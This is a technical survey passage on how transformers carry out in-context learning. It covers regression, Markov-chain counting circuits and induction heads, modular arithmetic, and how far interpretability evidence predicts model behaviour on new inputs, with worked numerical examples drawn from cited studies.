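One hybrid design extrapolated well, with an error of only 0.08 on the largest coefficients. A transformer converted the inputs into features without seeing the labels, and a built-in ridge regression step then fitted the labels. This design guarantees that predictions are linear in the labels, which is the part of the algorithm that training did not find.

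Adjusting the attention temperature can help with other distribution shifts. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derive the best temperature for linear regression with a simplified form of softmax attention. In their model, the learned part of the prediction is inversely proportional to the temperature. With long contexts, doubling the inputs makes the estimate of w four times too large, as in the linear attention layer described earlier, and a temperature of 4 corrects this. Without label noise, the best temperature does not depend on the size of w, so the formula gives no reason to expect temperature to fix errors on larger coefficients. Using the formula also requires information about the new input distribution.

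### Why softmax attention cannot multiply exactly

Gradient descent and the Newton iteration both need products of numbers from the context, such as yᵢxᵢ. A softmax layer outputs a weighted average of values, each a linear function of one token plus a constant. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so if the numbers in the tokens are large and we double them all, the output can grow at most in proportion, while a product of two of them quadruples.

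Liu and colleagues proved that one softmax layer with a single head cannot square every input exactly, so it cannot multiply exactly either. It can still approximate these operations over a limited range. In their tests, two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear functions with squared errors of about 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers reached only about 10⁻⁶ on multiplication.

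The growth argument extends to a whole standard transformer, because the outputs of its feed-forward layers, normalization layers and additions also grow at most in proportion to their inputs. For fixed weights and context length, the transformer's output can therefore grow no faster than the largest number in the prompt, even without final normalization. If we multiply both w and the query by c, the labels grow by a factor of c but the right answer grows by a factor of c², so for large enough c the network's prediction must be too small in magnitude. Multiplying w alone makes the right answer grow only by a factor of c, so this limit does not explain the failures on larger coefficients either.

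BaseConv, the architecture that Liu and colleagues compared with transformers, avoids this limit because its layers multiply pairs of numbers directly. The researchers set the weights of a 100-layer BaseConv network by hand so that it ran gradient descent, with a squared error of about 10⁻¹³.

Training a network to find such weights was harder, and exact multiplication is not enough for extrapolation. Linear attention can multiply exactly, like BaseConv, but it did about as badly as the transformer in the earlier tests on longer vectors w. In the same tests, the error of BaseConv trained on single gradient steps grew about 10,000 times less than the transformer's.

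Random differences between training batches also kept the error well above the limit set by computer arithmetic. Liu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate according to how well the gradients from different batches agreed, and averaged the weight updates over time. The averaging alone reduced the final error by a factor of up to 100,000. Adding feed-forward and normalization layers increased the error by a factor of up to a million. With the improved training procedure, networks could learn up to four gradient steps at once before training became unstable.

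### More examples than in training

Attention can spread out as the context gets longer. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all attention scores stay within fixed limits, every token's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. For example, a token whose score is 4 higher than all the others receives 78% of the weight among 16 tokens, but 26% among 160 and 3% among 1,600. This harms tasks that depend on a single example.

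Dividing by the total weight also hides how many examples there are, which matters for Bayesian prediction because more examples should reduce the influence of the prior. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) shows that linear attention can count tokens exactly at any length, because each token adds the same amount. Without layer normalization, softmax attention's worst-case error grows with the length.

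Yet the same division can keep an iterative algorithm stable. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, studied Gaussian-process regression, in which the prior covers whole functions and a kernel κ specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs correlate. They constructed a transformer whose layers repeatedly improve an estimate u of the posterior mean:

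u(x) ← (1 − ησ²)u(x) + η Σ κ(xᵢ, x)(yᵢ − u(xᵢ)).

Each layer adds the residuals of the context examples, weighted by their similarity to x, and slightly shrinks the old estimate. Here σ² is the noise variance and η is a step size fixed in the weights. A parallel calculation gives the posterior variance.

The iteration converges only if η is less than 2/(λ + σ²), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities between the examples. This eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of examples n. Suppose λ = n/2, σ² = 0.2 and η = 0.025. With 128 examples, each layer multiplies the error in the corresponding direction by about −0.6, which leaves almost nothing after 32 layers. With 200 examples, the factor is −1.5, and 32 layers multiply the error by almost 500,000. The exact posterior has no such limit on n.

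Normalized attention divides the similarities by their sum. The largest eigenvalue of the rescaled problem is then at most 1 + σ², so one step size works for any n. The construction also uses the sum to rescale the shrinkage term, which restores information about the number of examples.

Kang and colleagues tested this prediction on 32-layer networks trained with 64 to 128 examples. On contexts of 40 to 200 examples, the unnormalized network's error rose sharply outside the training range, while the normalized network's error stayed stable.

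Even with normalization, the problem gets harder as the number of examples, n, grows. For a Gaussian-shaped kernel, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows in proportion to n. Kang and colleagues proved that their construction can maintain a given accuracy with a number of layers proportional to n. In tests with up to 1,024 examples, deeper networks and wider training ranges gave better predictions, but each network's error still increased with n.

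These trained networks were less constrained than the construction but kept much of its structure, including restrictions on the query and key matrices. The experiments support predictions about this iterative algorithm, but Kang and colleagues say the results do not establish whether ordinary training would produce it.

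## Counting circuits for Markov chains

Researchers have traced the computation of standard softmax transformers in more detail on another task, predicting the next symbol of a Markov chain. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. Its transition matrix lists these probabilities for every current symbol.

The experiments in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* resemble the regression experiments with a finite list of tasks. The researchers drew K random transition matrices over ten symbols and kept this set, S, fixed. Each training sequence had 256 symbols from one chain in S. A two-layer transformer with softmax attention, feed-forward blocks and normalization learned to predict each symbol from those before it. The researchers then tested it on chains that had zero probability in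 training, newly drawn from the same distribution as those in S.

### Recognizing a chain or estimating one

A network can recognize which training chain produced the context, or it can estimate a new chain from the context alone. Either way, it can use the frequencies of single symbols or of transitions (pairs of neighboring symbols), which gives four procedures.

Transition counting estimates the probability that symbol b follows the current symbol a as

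(m + 1)/(n + C),

where m is the number of times b has followed a in the context, n is the number of times any symbol has followed a, and C is the number of symbols. This is the posterior mean under the distribution that generated the matrices. Symbol counting ignores the current symbol and uses the same formula with m as the number of times b has occurred and n as the length of the context.

Recognition by transitions weights each chain in S by the probability that it would produce the observed transitions, and averages the chains' predictions. This is the Bayes posterior under the actual training prior, like the finite-task posterior in regression. Recognition by symbols averages the same predictions but calculates the weights from each chain's long-run symbol frequencies, so the order of the symbols doesn't affect the weights.

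Recognition requires the network to store S but needs less context. With 128 training chains, recognition by transitions comes close to its best performance after about 100 symbols. Transition counting needs about 10,000 symbols to do about as well on the same chains.

### A context from outside S

An example shows how differently the procedures can extrapolate. Let S contain two equally likely chains on the symbols A and B. One repeats the current symbol with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. The context, ABABABABABA, comes from a chain outside S that switches symbols with probability 0.9.

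All ten transitions in this context are switches. They are 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely under the second training chain as under the first, so the posterior over S puts almost all its weight on the second chain and predicts B with probability 0.4. Both training chains spend half their time on each symbol, so recognition by symbols cannot distinguish them and predicts B with probability 0.25, the average of 0.1 and 0.4. Symbol counting gives B a probability of 6/13, because B has occurred 5 times among 11 symbols. Transition counting gives 6/7, because B has followed A all 5 times.

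| Procedure | Probability of B after ABABABABABA | Probability of B after A in a very long context |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition by transitions (posterior over S) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Recognition by symbols | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Symbol counting | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Transition counting | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The correct probability is 0.9, and only transition counting makes B the more likely symbol. No symbol in the context has repeated, but the posterior over S still favors a repeat.

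A network trained on many two-symbol chains would be a poor test of these differences. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on such chains in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, and transition counting almost never became the main procedure, even with 2,048 chains. They suggest that two-symbol chains are easy to memorize. Recognition would also work well because only two numbers describe each chain. With 2,048 random training chains, a new chain is typically within about 0.01 of one of them, so recognition and transition counting give similar answers in long contexts. Ten-symbol chains have 90 free numbers, so the nearest training chain is usually much further away.

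### How an induction head counts transitions

Softmax attention can count transitions with an induction head, a pair of attention layers that researchers first identified in large language models. In the first layer, each token attends to the token before it and stores a copy of that symbol separately from its own. In the second layer, the last token attends to the earlier tokens whose stored symbol matches its own symbol, and averages those tokens' own symbols.

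In the example, the last symbol is A. The five tokens that store A as their previous symbol are all Bs, so the head's average is 100% B. Transition counting gives B a probability of 6/7 because its formula includes added counts that the average does not. A feed-forward block after the head can adjust the frequencies and convert them into the log probabilities that the output requires.

The result depends on how strongly the second layer prefers matching tokens. Leave out the first token, which has no predecessor, and suppose that matching tokens score β higher than the rest. The head then predicts B with probability

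e^β/(e^β + 1).

This is 0.5, the symbol frequency, when β is 0. It rises to 0.88 when β is 2 and 0.98 when β is 4. Increasing β alone therefore turns symbol counting into transition counting.

This description implies that longer contexts dilute the first layer's attention to the previous token, which is a single token among more and more others. The second layer's attention stays focused because the number of matches grows with the length. Suppose the previous token scores 8 higher than the rest, β is 4, and A and B alternate perfectly. With the simplified attention formulas in *Distinct mechanisms*, the predicted probability of B is about 0.98 after 256 symbols, 0.95 after 2,560 and 0.75 after 25,600, whereas exact transition counting would approach 1. These numbers are calculated from the simplified formulas, not measured on the trained two-layer transformer, which encodes position differently.

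### The circuits in trained networks

To find out which connections each procedure uses, the researchers disabled them one at a time, replacing the vector each connection carries with its average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They then disabled all the unimportant connections together to check that the remaining circuit still gave similar predictions.

For symbol counting, the first attention layer averages over the whole context, and the first feed-forward block turns this average into a prediction. Recognition by symbols combines the same average with the current symbol, and both feed-forward blocks help retrieve the stored probabilities. For transition counting, the network forms an induction head. In the trained network, the matching step uses symbol pairs re-encoded by the first feed-forward block, although an induction head does not need this block.

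Recognition by transitions uses a different circuit. The first attention layer again retrieves the previous symbol, and the first feed-forward block encodes each pair of neighboring symbols as a vector λ. The second attention layer attends almost evenly to the whole context and averages these vectors:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).

The second feed-forward block calculates the prediction from φ, called a task vector, and the current symbol. The encoding λ has to be nonlinear. If it were a sum of one vector per symbol, the average would show how often each symbol occurs but not which symbols follow which.

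The best evidence for this circuit comes from swapping task vectors. When the task vector from a sequence generated by one training chain was inserted while the network read a sequence from another, the network predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities. Linear decoders also recovered the posterior probabilities of the training chains from φ better than they recovered the transition frequencies. This is direct evidence that the network represents something close to the Bayes posterior over S.

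The description is less complete for networks trained on 64 or 128 chains. In these networks, the traced recognition circuit performed poorly on its own, and restoring a few connections helped only a little. Swapping task vectors still worked, so the general structure is probably right but the traced circuit is missing important connections.

The two 2-point circuits respond differently to a chain outside S. In transition counting, the induction head estimates the new chain's transition frequencies and predicts almost optimally. In recognition by transitions, the circuit produces a task vector that reflects the new chain's similarity to the training chains, and its predictions are much worse. Even when a network is known to use the recognition circuit, the exact posterior may not predict its output. In a variant with sparse transition matrices, where most transitions are very improbable,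 the training loss showed that networks had learned recognition by transitions, but their outputs did not closely match the posterior. The researchers suggest that the posterior makes extreme predictions on new chains, which the networks do not reproduce.

A circuit that follows the formula for φ exactly differs from the posterior in another way. It cannot become more certain as more of the same evidence accumulates, because φ is an average. The transformer that estimated hidden means from counts has the same limitation.

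### How the number of chains decides which circuit forms

All the networks first learned to count symbols. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to recognize chains by their symbols and, gradually, by their transitions. Those trained on more chains abruptly formed an induction head instead. As in the regression experiments, networks trained on an intermediate number of chains generalized for a while and later returned to memorization. The earlier estimate of 5,000 chains is the point at which this return stops happening, and a second extrapolation puts it at about 7,000.

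They explain the lower threshold as the result of competition between circuits. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorizing more chains takes longer. The first circuit to predict well receives most of the further training, which slows the other's development. Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the growth of previous-symbol attention, without changing the network's computation, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second feed-forward block the identity of the training chain sped up memorization and raised the threshold about tenfold.

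Near the threshold, the random seed determines which algorithm a network learns. Of 64 networks trained with different seeds on 94 chains, some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. At that stage, the two groups would have extrapolated to new chains very differently.

The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the block that reads the task vector lowered the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten. The threshold rose roughly exponentially with the dimension of the task vector, up to about 100 dimensions, which is the number of entries in a transition matrix.

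With a large enough task vector and very many training chains, the simplified circuit also learned to generalize, and its predictions approached those of transition counting even though it had no induction head. A network whose predictions closely match transition counting therefore does not necessarily have an induction head. The simplified circuit and an induction head could respond differently to longer contexts or unusual transition frequencies.

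The researchers also explain why training produces the induction head. They reduced the network to two attention layers with a few trainable parameters and calculated how the loss changes when attention is almost uniform. Random chains return to the symbol from two steps earlier slightly more often than chance, so attending to the previous symbol in the first layer slightly lowers the loss. A similar correlation strengthens matching in the second layer. Both attention patterns grow slowly until the softmax amplifies them, and the loss then falls abruptly.

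This theory made two successful predictions. When the researchers resampled the second-to-last symbol, which removes the first incentive, previous-symbol attention grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory also predicts that, when every training context has the same length N, the head forms in time proportional to N/log N, so increasing N from 256 to 1,024 should multiply that time by about 3.2. This scaling held in both the reduced network and a less simplified transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent, but the researchers note that the theory does not cover more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings.

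### Competition during training

Park and colleagues had identified the same four procedures two years earlier, in two-layer transformers trained on sequences of 512 symbols. They modeled each network's output as a weighted average of the four procedures' predictions and fitted the weights at many points in training. With 64 training chains, the procedure with the largest weight changed from symbol counting to transition counting after about 600 steps. After about 1,000 steps, the weight began to shift gradually to recognition by transitions, which has a lower loss on those chains.

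Weights fitted only on training chains also predicted how the error on new chains fell and then rose again, though the predicted errors were slightly too high. Extrapolation was thus successfully predicted from ordinary behavior, without tracing a circuit. The prediction depended on having the right candidate procedures, and the new chains came from the same random distribution as the training chains.

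A harder test used a context that repeated the symbols 0, 1, 2. This pattern suggests three transitions with probabilities above 99%, but under the distribution that generated the chains, a given transition has only a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of being that likely. A network in its transition-counting phase continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After further training moved it to recognition by transitions, it followed a similar training chain instead, and its accuracy fell to one third.

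Park and colleagues also explain why longer contexts can make recognition worse on new ten-symbol chains. More context concentrates the posterior on a single training chain, but even the nearest one is usually a worse guess than the average of all the chains. Two independently drawn chains are on average twice as far apart, in squared distance, as either is from the average of the distribution, and in 90 dimensions few pairs are much closer than that.

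The two groups agree on the four procedures, on symbol counting as the starting point in their main experiments, and on the temporary phase of transition counting. They also found similar attention patterns. During transition counting, the second layer attended mostly to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and during recognition its attention became almost uniform again. Park and colleagues call their evidence about mechanisms preliminary. The later experiments, which disabled connections and swapped task vectors, provide stronger evidence.

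As in regression, the threshold depends on the network. When Park and colleagues made the network four times as wide and kept the amount of computation the same, the number of chains needed for transition counting to appear rose from 64 to about 1,024. Replacing the positional encoding raised it from 64 to 256.

### Modular arithmetic

The circuits for Markov chains estimate frequencies, whereas *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks that require exact calculation. Each task is a rule z = ax + by mod 29, where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. A transformer sees examples (x, y, z) of the rule and has to predict z for a new pair (x, y). There are 841 possible rules, and six-layer networks trained on at least 256 of them could predict z for rules absent from training.

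He and colleagues propose that the network writes the query as a weighted sum of the example inputs, then combines their answers with the same weights. For example, suppose the rule is 3x + 5y mod 29, so (1, 0) has the answer 3 and (1, 1) has the answer 8. The query (10, 4) equals 6 × (1, 0) + 4 × (1, 1), so its answer is 6 × 3 + 4 × 8 = 50, or 21 mod 29. The network can compute this without working out the coefficients 3 and 5.

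After a single example, networks answered correctly when the query was a multiple of the example input. Both this procedure and the posterior under a uniform prior over all 841 rules predict this pattern. One nonzero example leaves 29 possible rules, which agree on multiples of its input and give 29 different answers to any other query. After several examples, four-layer networks combined them well, while two-layer networks often failed. Limited depth explains this failure better than the posterior does, because two independent examples are enough to determine the rule.

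He and colleagues recovered part of the mechanism. In a two-layer network, they found an attention head that arranges pairs of numbers in nested circles, in an order that turns multiplication into addition. Another head seems to rescale the examples. These structures were weaker or absent in networks that did not generalize. The researchers did not find a head that adds the rescaled examples, and they say they do not understand every part of the deeper networks, which perform this addition best.

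### Dynamical systems

Transition counting may also explain some forecasts of physical systems. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) trained two-layer transformers on binned values of one variable from a single simulated system. Without further training, the networks could forecast a different system better than simple baselines such as predicting the mean.

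Bao and colleagues propose that the networks treat several recent values together as the current state and then estimate how often each state leads to the next. Using several values makes sense because one variable rarely determines a system's state. By Takens' theorem, 2d + 1 successive values are generally enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system whose long-run motion has d dimensions. The number of past values that best described the networks' forecasts did grow in proportion to d, although the networks had trained only on low-dimensional systems.

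The forecasts also reproduced the main timescales of the new systems. As contexts got longer, the error in the forecast long-run distribution fell in proportion to 1/C, where C here is the context length. Transition counting would produce this rate, because the error in each estimated frequency shrinks like 1/√C and this measure depends on the square of that error. Many other statistical estimators would improve at the same rate.

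Bao and colleagues drew this evidence from outputs and summaries of the attention patterns, and did not trace a circuit as the Markov-chain researchers did. Their results also suggest that the networks do more than count. Forecast errors were larger when the new system's transitions differed more from the training system's, whereas a procedure that only counted transitions in the context would not depend on the training system.

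## How often the mechanism is known well enough to predict behavior

Researchers have identified in-context algorithms with evidence ranging from matches between a model's outputs and a known algorithm's to the effects of disabling connections inside the model. How useful this evidence is for predicting behavior on new inputs depends on which other algorithms it rules out.

### What each kind of evidence rules out

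Suppose a network outputs 2.0 for the context (1, 3), (1, 3) and the query x = 1. It might be running ridge regression with penalty 1, which gives Σxy/(Σx² + 1) = 6/3, or it might be the linear attention layer described earlier, which always multiplies Σxy by 1/3 on two-example contexts. The table lists what a researcher would find in each case, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | Ridge regression | Linear attention layer |
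|---|---|---|
| Output for (1, 3) twice | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Value of Σxy decoded from the activations | 6 | 6 |
| Weights of the part that computes Σxy | The same | The same |
| Output after overwriting Σxy with 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Output for (2, 6) twice, predicted in advance | 2.7 | 8.0 |

If every tested context has two examples with inputs of 1, the two procedures have identical formulas, so matching outputs cannot distinguish them. Decoding Σxy from the network, as Akyürek and colleagues did with Xᵀy, rules out only procedures that never compute it. The network may not use Σxy even when it can be decoded.

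A network's weights determine its output for every input, so matching all of them to a proposed algorithm would show that the network implements it. Von Oswald and colleagues came close to this for a single linear attention layer. In larger networks, researchers can usually match only a part, such as one attention head, and the rest of the network may change that part's effect. An intervention tests the part inside the working network, so it is usually better evidence than a partial match.

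Overwriting Σxy with 3 shows that the network uses this quantity, but it doesn't distinguish ridge regression from the layer, because both then output 1.0. Changing Σx² from 2 to 5 instead would distinguish them, because ridge regression would give 1.0 and the layer would still give 2.0. Even then, the network might respond correctly to values of Σx² that occurred in training but incorrectly to 8, the value produced when the example (2, 6) appears twice.

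Only a test on such inputs can settle this, and the test is most convincing if the researcher states the prediction beforehand. A correct numerical prediction is stronger evidence than a correct choice between two outcomes, which a guess would get right half the time.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They describe an imaginary translation model whose training data include male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could represent "doctor" or "male", and researchers could not determine which by intervening on the training sentences. The distinction matters because the model would be biased only if the neuron represented "doctor".

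### Forecasting which rule a network follows

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction directly on 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses as true or false. The forecasting problem is the same as for in-context learning, although these networks learned a rule in their weights instead of from examples in the prompt.

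Two rules fit all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading left to right, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. The 1,000 test strings, such as ")(", satisfied only the counting rule.

All 270 networks classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly. On the test strings, 66 always answered true, as the counting rule requires, and 28 answered false at least 90% of the time, close to the nesting rule. Of the rest, 18 relied only on the first symbol. They could not have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it misclassifies about half of the false ones, so their outputs on those strings would not have revealed it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar data.

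The forecast was based on attention from the final token on ordinary strings. Some heads separated the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. If a network had a head that did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings, the forecast was that the network would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head answered false on most test strings. The forecast identified 68% of all the networks that did so.

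A harder test used networks that were not used in the fitting. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | Held-out networks chosen at random | Networks with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
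| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On the random split, the best forecast did not use the networks' internals. Attention helped more when the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that the forecaster had not seen.

A second experiment tests the effect of random seeds more directly, since its 79 networks shared an architecture and differed essentially only in their seeds. The networks turned statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. In the test sentences, such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", only the second rule gives a grammatical question.

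The forecast again relied on a type of attention head, this time one that attended to the main auxiliary. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% mostly followed the grammatical rule, which was 85% of all the networks that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks did so. The forecast was therefore right for about 72% of the networks, compared with 67% for always predicting the grammatical rule. The gain is small, though Li and colleagues also report a ranking score of 0.76 on held-out networks.

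They then tested whether the predictive heads caused the behavior by making every attention head spread its attention evenly. In the parentheses task, networks with heads that consistently attended to violations of the nesting rule in the test strings followed the rule less after the change. Networks with heads that attended to violations only when the string ended in one followed the rule more. Both types of head predicted nesting, but the second type had been suppressing it. In the question task, disabling the predictive heads changed the results by less than one percentage point.

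The same intervention lowered the parentheses networks' accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on ordinary and test strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Testing an intervention only on familiar inputs can therefore miss a component that matters greatly on unfamiliar ones.

### Forecasting when a language model will be wrong

Causal evidence was more useful in a study of a language model. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods for predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered a prompt correctly. Both methods start from a mechanism that earlier researchers had proposed for the task. In one task, a prompt introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The proposed mechanism first determines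 whether the answer is the first or second name, then outputs that name.

They located this "first or second" variable by searching the activations for directions along which swapping values between two prompts changed the answer as the mechanism implies. The two methods use these directions differently.

Counterfactual simulation copies the variable's value from the test prompt into other prompts that the model answers correctly. If the value is "second", the model should give the second name in each of those prompts. The more reliably it does so, the higher the probability the method assigns to the original answer being correct.

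Value probing trains a linear classifier to read the variable from the same directions and uses the classifier's confidence as the forecast. Low confidence can mean that the activations lie between the two values or outside the range seen in training.

Huang and colleagues used four tasks besides the name task. In PriceTag, the model judges whether a price lies between two bounds. RAVEL tests factual knowledge, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and UnlearnHP tests instruction following. The researchers shifted each task in two ways, for example by adding typos, translating or rephrasing prompts, or changing the currency.

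For comparison, they used the model's output probabilities and probes trained to predict correctness from activations chosen without regard to their causal role. Scores give the probability that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Counterfactual simulation had the best score in eight of the ten shifted settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over the earlier methods. When the currency changed in PriceTag, it scored 0.86, while output probabilities and a probe on the last prompt token both scored about 0.63. Value probing usually did worse than counterfactual simulation.

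The advantage depended on knowing the mechanism. Huang and colleagues report no improvement over output probabilities on MMLU, where the proposed mechanism covers little more than the multiple-choice format.

These methods need the model's activations on the shifted prompt, so they cannot predict its behavior before the prompt is run. They can warn that an answer may be wrong, but they cannot predict which wrong answer the model will give. Causation may have mattered more here than for Li and colleagues because they compared many networks on familiar inputs, where a side effect of learning a rule can distinguish networks that learned it from those that did not. When judging one network's answers on changing inputs, it helps to check the variable that produces those answers.

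*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition on a harder version of this problem. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved. They must use the model's internals to predict whether it will still succeed after a specified kind of change. The organizers write each solution as a short program, so they can change the numbers and calculate the new answer.

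In preliminary tests on an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last input token was right 58% of the time (± about 8 percentage points), and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69% of the time (± about 10 points). Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe was barely distinguishable from guessing.

### Gradient descent in pretrained language models

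Most of the algorithms discussed so far come from networks trained directly on regression problems or Markov chains. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that results from such networks provide little evidence about models trained on ordinary text. Some researchers had claimed that models trained on ordinary text learn from examples in the prompt by an implicit form of gradient descent, so Shen and colleagues looked for signs of it in LLaMA-7B.

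They first compared LLaMA's weights with those required by the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. At LLaMA's size, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, but LLaMA's actual matrices had far fewer entries near zero. This is only weak evidence that LLaMA doesn't implement the construction, because rotating the coordinates in which a network stores its tokens, keys and queries fills the matrices with nonzero numbers without changing the computation.

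Their argument from order is stronger. With the examples (1, 3) and (1, 1), one gradient step at rate 0.8 on the average loss gives w = 1.6 in either order. LLaMA's predictions changed when the examples were reordered, so it cannot have been using this procedure exactly. Taking a separate step for each example gives 1.28 if (1, 3) comes first and 2.56 if it comes last, but LLaMA was more sensitive to order than networks fine-tuned one example at a time.

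The same argument counts against some Bayesian accounts. If the examples are independent given the task, as in the regression experiments, the posterior does not depend on their order either. A Bayesian model of text could still depend on order, because neighboring sentences in real documents are not independent.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on the examples they otherwise put in the prompt, and compared the ten most probable next tokens under fine-tuning and prompting. These predictions differed more than those from two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49% on four classification datasets, and it took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%.

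These results show that prompting LLaMA is not equivalent to fine-tuning it, but they do not rule out gradient descent on a smaller model encoded in its activations. Shen and colleagues tried updating only part of one middle or deep layer, but testing every possible part was computationally infeasible.

### Copying random tokens

Induction heads are a better-supported mechanism in language models, and they imply that a model should be able to continue a repeated sequence whatever its tokens are. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested this with sequences of random tokens, which models could not have memorized. The model saw a random pattern followed by a target token, then unrelated tokens, then the pattern again, and had to output the target.

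Pythia language models with at least 410 million parameters were right more than 98% of the time on ten-token patterns, but they did worse on rarer tokens. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the correlation between accuracy and a measure of rarity was −0.76. The gap persisted through training, so Niu and colleagues conclude that the models neither simply recall their training data nor run a symbolic algorithm that ignores what the tokens are.

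However, an induction head could produce this gap if it matches rare tokens less strongly, because weaker matching makes the correct token less probable. Niu and colleagues did not measure matching strength, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is correct, the mechanism is still an induction head, but predicting its accuracy requires knowing how strongly it matches each token.

Other patterns exposed larger failures. In one task, each example showed four random tokens followed by a copy of the token at a fixed position. The 12-billion-parameter model was right 78% of the time for the first position and 90% for the last, but only 22% for the second and 30% for the third. Choosing one of the four at random would be right 25% of the time. A program that copied the token at a given position would be equally accurate for all four positions.

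### Three accounts of one task

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk between neighboring words. After about 1,000 words, the model assigned about 90% of its probability to valid next words, and a two-dimensional projection of its activations had come to resemble the grid. They took this as evidence that the model reorganizes its representations to fit the grid and uses them to make predictions.

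*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposed a simpler explanation. Every word that has followed "apple" in the walk is a neighbor of "apple", so the model can predict a valid next word by recalling which words followed "apple" earlier. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads reduced the probability of a valid next word from about 90% to 40%, and disabling 32 previous-token heads reduced it to 30%. Disabling 32 other heads left it at about 85%.

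Without the induction heads, performance collapsed but the grid remained visible. The grid is therefore not enough for good predictions, although decoding alone might have suggested it was.

Arditi showed that the grid could arise as a by-product of previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding word, always a neighbor on the grid. Suppose each word starts with a random vector and we add the average vector of its neighbors. For the four central words, the cosine similarity rises from about 0 to 0.4 between neighbors and to only 0.1 between diagonal pairs. This step alone makes the grid visible in the projection. It does not explain why the grid appears only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

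Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model uses both induction and a representation of the whole graph. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words and found both shapes in the activations, in perpendicular directions. They also replaced the final token's activations in a ring prompt with those from a grid prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this swap transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbors, including neighbors that had never followed that word in the ring prompt.

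This intervention does not rule out a pure induction account. A walk of 1,400 words on the grid crosses each connection about 29 times in each direction, so induction heads could have retrieved the missing neighbors before the researchers copied the activations. The geometric evidence is mixed. On the ring, their numerical measure should fall as connected words move closer together, but it rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, although this difference is within the uncertainty.

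A better test would leave one connection out of a long grid walk and check whether the model predicts it. A model using only induction would not favor that connection, while a model that had inferred the grid should. The two accounts make the same predictions on most ordinary walks, so knowing the mechanism would matter in cases like this one.

The evidence from language models is weaker for regression. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters predicted unfamiliar numerical functions about as accurately as Gaussian-process regression, and much better than copying the nearest example. This accuracy shows that the models do more than retrieve an example, but not which procedure they use, because many regression procedures would have similar errors.

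### What it costs to analyze one model

Useful forecasts may not require a complete description of a network. Li and colleagues predicted rules from a few attention patterns, and Huang and colleagues predicted errors from a few variables. Huang and colleagues found that representations that controlled the model's answers more accurately were generally better at predicting correctness, until that control was nearly perfect. Better methods for finding mechanisms may therefore also improve forecasts. Researchers can already intervene on fairly large models. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports interventions on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

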